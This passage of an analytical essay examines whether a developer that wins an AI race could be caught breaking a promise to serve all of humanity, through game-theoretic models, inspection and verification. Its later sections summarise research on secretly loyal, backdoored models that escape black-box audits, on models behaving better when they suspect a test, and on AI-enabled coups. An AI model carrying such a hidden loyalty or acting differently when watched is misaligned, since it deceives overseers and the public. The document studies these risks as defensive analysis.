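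Rivals in different countries may not respond to the same cues. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) offered players in India and the United States a choice between two unequal divisions and an equal one. Without a prominent label, players chose the equal division most often. When the experimenters made one of the unequal divisions prominent, the Indian players were more likely to follow the cue, while the Americans responded more when the equal division was prominent.

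Some historical evidence suggests that focal points can work between states with a great deal at stake. Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the United States and the Soviet Union may have had a tacit agreement to give way in each other's spheres of influence. This might help explain why the Americans didn't intervene when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, and why the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba. But this is an interpretation after the event, and both superpowers could still hurt each other if the agreement broke down.

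The ability to respond also greatly increases cooperation in the laboratory. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2009), pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, with earnings building up continuously and both players free to change their choice at any moment. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation rose to 90 per cent or more. Pairs who played eight separate rounds cooperated less than half as much, and those who played only once hardly cooperated at all. When the experimenters divided the minute into shorter periods, cooperation rose almost in proportion, and with one-second periods it came close to the continuous level. A player who defected could gain only until the partner noticed and did the same, whereas a developer that departs from its promise after winning may face no response at all.

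## Whether a broken promise could be caught and punished in time

A winner thinking of breaking its promise has to weigh the gain against the chance that someone will catch it while they can still punish it. That chance depends on how much power the losers of the race still have and whether anyone outside the winning project can tell whose values its AI serves.

### How likely detection has to be

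Suppose that if a winner breaks its promise, outsiders have a chance *c* of catching it in time and, if they do, take everything it has. Breaking the promise is then worth 1 − *c* on average. In the two-developer example, the all-humanity outcome is worth 0.6, so the winner keeps its promise only if *c* is at least 40 per cent. If a developer values that outcome at 0.95, because it expects humanity to come round to its views, 5 per cent is enough. If it values the outcome at only 0.1, *c* must be at least 90 per cent.

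To punish a winner for breaking its promise, somebody has to notice the breach and convince enough other people that it happened, and those people have to act together while the winner is still vulnerable. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of success once the one before it has succeeded, the winner faces only a 34 per cent chance of losing everything, which is too low to deter it. Deterring it would require a chance of about 74 per cent at each step.

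A milder penalty requires better detection. If outsiders could reduce a departing winner's payoff only to 0.3, they would have to catch it at least 57 per cent of the time to deter it. If they only made it install the all-humanity target, it would get 0.6 when they caught it and 1 when they didn't, so it would lose nothing by trying.

Outsiders also have to avoid punishing the innocent. If they have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly condemning a developer that kept its promise, keeping it is worth only 0.54, and *c* has to rise to 46 per cent. If they condemned honest and dishonest developers equally often, breaking the promise would be worth more than keeping it, however often they caught the dishonest ones.

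### Why it helps to meet again

If two developers expected to build many generations of AI, with an even chance each time of being first, breaking a promise might bring a small gain now and a lasting loss afterwards. Suppose both keep their promises until one of them breaks its own, and neither keeps them after that. In the two-developer example, a developer that breaks its promise alone gets 0.8 instead of 0.6 in that round, and 0.5 instead of 0.6 in every later one.

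Let *δ* be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. It covers both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next round. The developer does best by keeping its promise if

0.6/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 0.8 + 0.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is at least two-thirds. If the developer is perfectly patient, so that *δ* is just the chance of another round, it must expect at least two more rounds on average.

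This calculation assumes that developers decide before they know who will be first. A developer that has already won a round gains 0.4 by departing, instead of 0.2, so *δ* has to be at least 0.8, which means a patient winner must expect at least four more rounds. If a rival takes two rounds to notice a departure, even a developer that decides in advance needs a *δ* of about 0.82.

If one side wins decisively, there is no next round, so *δ* is zero and the winner departs from the promise. A slow, contested lead might leave several rounds, as long as the losers can still catch up. But if departing in one round gave the winner a better than 60 per cent chance of winning each later round, a future in which both sides departed would be worth more to it than sharing, so the prospect would no longer deter it.

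In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges examines how developers could stop their AI systems from fighting each other. Torges treats this as a coordination game, in which nobody has to monitor an agreement because whoever leaves it suffers too, and compares repeated play to developers releasing one improved system after another. In that model, agreement is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead and the others adapt to its choice. Torges adds that such a leader might gain a decisive advantage anyway. For an all-humanity target, this would mean that developers could agree most easily when nobody could hold the winner to the agreement.

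Repetition can also delay agreement. Torges points out that a party may refuse to coordinate in one round, hoping for better terms later. Two developers that expected ten more generations of AI might spend the first few fighting over whose votes should count for more.

### How much time outsiders would have

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be slow and contested or sudden and decisive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, once AI does all the work of AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. A rival four months behind would then be as outclassed as GPT-2 was by ChatGPT, which came out about three years later. The rival might not find out how far behind it was, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing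 them.

Outsiders may not recognize their last chance to act. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly even when developers add data and computing power at a steady rate. Goldstein also argues that two sides are more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win. Outsiders might attack a developer that had done nothing wrong because they expected a jump, or wait too long because they didn't expect one.

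Bostrom and colleagues note that international rules and institutions typically take years or decades to design and set up, and that existing agreements might weaken when everything is changing quickly. They think the world may need a way to make and impose global decisions much faster than it negotiates treaties. They also imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A winner with such an AI might be caught in time and still persuade people that it had done nothing wrong.

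### Reading an AI's instructions

In the 2025 LessWrong debate, Habryka suggested that inspectors could look at the AI's instructions, and favoured simple ones partly because they would be easier to inspect. A superintelligence might do more in an hour than people could review in a lifetime, but if everything it does follows from one set of instructions, inspectors need only check those. If they expect a rule that counts every living person once, they can look for any name, nationality or number that gives somebody extra weight.

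Inspecting an AI's instructions works only if the AI follows them. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Davidson and colleagues want those documents to forbid AI systems from helping with coups. But today's models learn how to behave largely from training, and a developer could publish one set of rules while training its AI on another.

Even rules that an AI follows can leave loopholes. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to obey any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would slow the work. Managers could then legally tell the AI to build its successor so that it secretly served them. An inspector might see nothing wrong with the first AI, because it obeys the law.

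### Loyalties that the instructions leave out

Davidson and colleagues say an AI has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve everybody while working for somebody else. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to build a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work would take many skilled people. Once AI systems do that work, a chief executive could order it without telling any human. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next.

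They think inspectors might detect a secret loyalty by testing an AI in an enormous range of situations, studying the activity inside it, or searching its training data. But the inspectors might be using weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, and the company might refuse them access, citing security or commercial secrecy.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a simple secret loyalty and then tried to detect it. They trained small versions of Qwen, an openly available language model, to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views and would benefit that politician by acting on them. In such conversations the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time, compared with at most 1 per cent when the conversation was about a different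 politician.

Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors who could question a model but not see its training. They tried five methods, including asking the model outright and starting its answer for it. All five failed when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and they still failed when the auditor also knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions to the middle-sized model got a revealing answer in 5 of 30 attempts.

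People inspecting a winning developer would have a good idea whom its AI might secretly favour, and five revealing answers would be plenty to raise the alarm. But in another version of the same model, where the examples that taught the loyalty made up only about 3 per cent of the training data, all 150 attempts to detect the loyalty failed, even though the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

One result shows that inspectors could easily condemn the wrong developer. Lamerton and Roger also used an automated auditor, and in the easiest version of the test they told it the politician's name and what triggered the loyalty. The auditor drew out disloyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of its audits of the smallest trained model, but in 70 per cent of its audits of the original model, which had no secret loyalty.

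Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate how worrying random samples of conversations were, and it picked out the planted ones even when they were rare, though less precisely. These were small models with a crude loyalty, so a superintelligence might be much harder to catch. Still, inspectors seem to have a much better chance if they can see an AI's training data as well as its outputs.

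### Models that suspect a test

An AI with a secret loyalty could behave well whenever it thought somebody was testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

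A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion did affect behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the company linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of the conversations it audited, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

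In another experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly, though only in one artificial task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a sentence that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

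This suggests that good behaviour in a test may reveal little about what an AI would do at other times, but not that Claude secretly serves anyone. An AI that always suspected a test would never find a safe moment to depart from its promised behaviour. Inspectors should worry more about an AI that can tell a test from real use, because they would find it hard to simulate convincingly the day its developer won the race.

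### Who gets to look

Outsiders can inspect only what a developer shows them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes less than a page to its claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would presumably cover a secret loyalty, is low. Three members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reviewed the section containing this claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review fairly lightweight because they had only the company's own report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

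METR published its review of the August risk report on 20 October. Two months is quick for a review, but Davidson thinks a leader might make three years' progress in four months.

Developers can also withdraw access they used to give. In September 2026, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without sending it to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute did test the next version before its release. Some outside testers have also had far less time to study new models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A developer that planned to break its promise could avoid timely inspection without openly cutting inspectors off, by releasing a new model while they were still testing the previous one.

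### Counting chips and checking values

Governments might require access by treaty. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studying how to verify AI agreements looked mainly for things that inspectors could count or measure. Inspectors might track advanced chips from the factory, visit data centres, measure their electricity use, and hear from employees who think their company is cheating. A developer might also have to keep records of each stage of training, so that inspectors could repeat a few stages at random and see whether the results matched.

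Most of these methods are better suited to an agreement about speed than to one about values. A developer that secretly trained a much larger AI than a treaty allowed would need many chips, which are hard to hide. But it could use the same chips for the same number of hours whether it trained an AI to serve everyone or to serve its own board of directors.

Repeating stages of training would be more useful, because it could show that the developer had used the data it declared. Inspectors could then search those data for planted examples, as Lamerton and Roger did. But inspectors would also have to keep watching after the main training had finished. Lamerton and Roger installed the loyalty in finished models using about 60,000 artificial conversations, a very small amount compared with a large language model's full training data.

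Limits on speed could still help protect a promise about values. If inspectors could stop any developer from getting far ahead, its rivals and its government would keep the power to punish it for breaking the promise, and it would have future dealings with them to worry about. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend sharing the most powerful AI with several independent groups so that they could keep one another in check.

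Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But nobody at a company can abolish government oversight alone, and they think some leaders will consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity appears. They also argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong safeguards now, while none of them knows who will end up in control.

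### What developers and governments have promised so far

OpenAI has made the best-known promise to serve everyone. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and in its 2018 charter it also promised to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power. These commitments fall short of a promise to give an AI an all-humanity target. A developer could aim an AI at the developer's own idea of what is good for people, without extrapolating anyone else's wishes, and believe it had kept its word.

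When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept its mission but changed the financial arrangements that backed it. Since 2019 it had limited what investors could earn, and the earliest could earn at most a hundred times their money. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company, much as under the windfall clause that Bostrom recommends. The restructuring replaced the limits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of them, and a right to more if the company's value rose far enough. The nonprofit may well do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful. But it no longer has a claim to everything above the limits, and the returns from a company that built a superintelligence might far exceed them.

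Outsiders did prevent a bigger change. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. The plan was public, the officials had months to object, and OpenAI needed their cooperation. A developer with a superintelligence might not give anyone that much notice.

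Anthropic changed a different kind of promise. Its original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. Critics raised this nine months later in a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The change was certain to be detected, since no inspector was needed to discover it, but the critics could punish it only with bad publicity.

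In one way, that promise should have been easier to keep than a promise about values, because a company that ignores a danger may suffer from it too. However, a promise to pause can require a large sacrifice in the middle of a race, when stopping alone lets rivals get ahead, whereas a promise about the winner's values requires almost none until somebody wins. A developer might therefore repeat its promise about values for years without rivals learning much about what it would do after winning.

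The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is more specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These dates let anyone check whether a company has kept its commitments. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline may face only embarrassment.

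Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for laws instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let a leading company shape the rules in its favour. Whatever Amodei's motives, a law could bind companies that would never make these promises, and could stop companies that had made them from dropping them when they became inconvenient.

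Anthropic's change of policy, the accord and Amodei's proposal all concern safety and the pace of development, not whose values an AI serves. An auditor could find that a company met every standard for internal controls without asking whom its AI would obey after a decisive win. But Amodei also wants companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give evaluators inside the company time to search the stronger model's training data for a secret loyalty before the model could pass it on to the next one, if the law required them to look for it.
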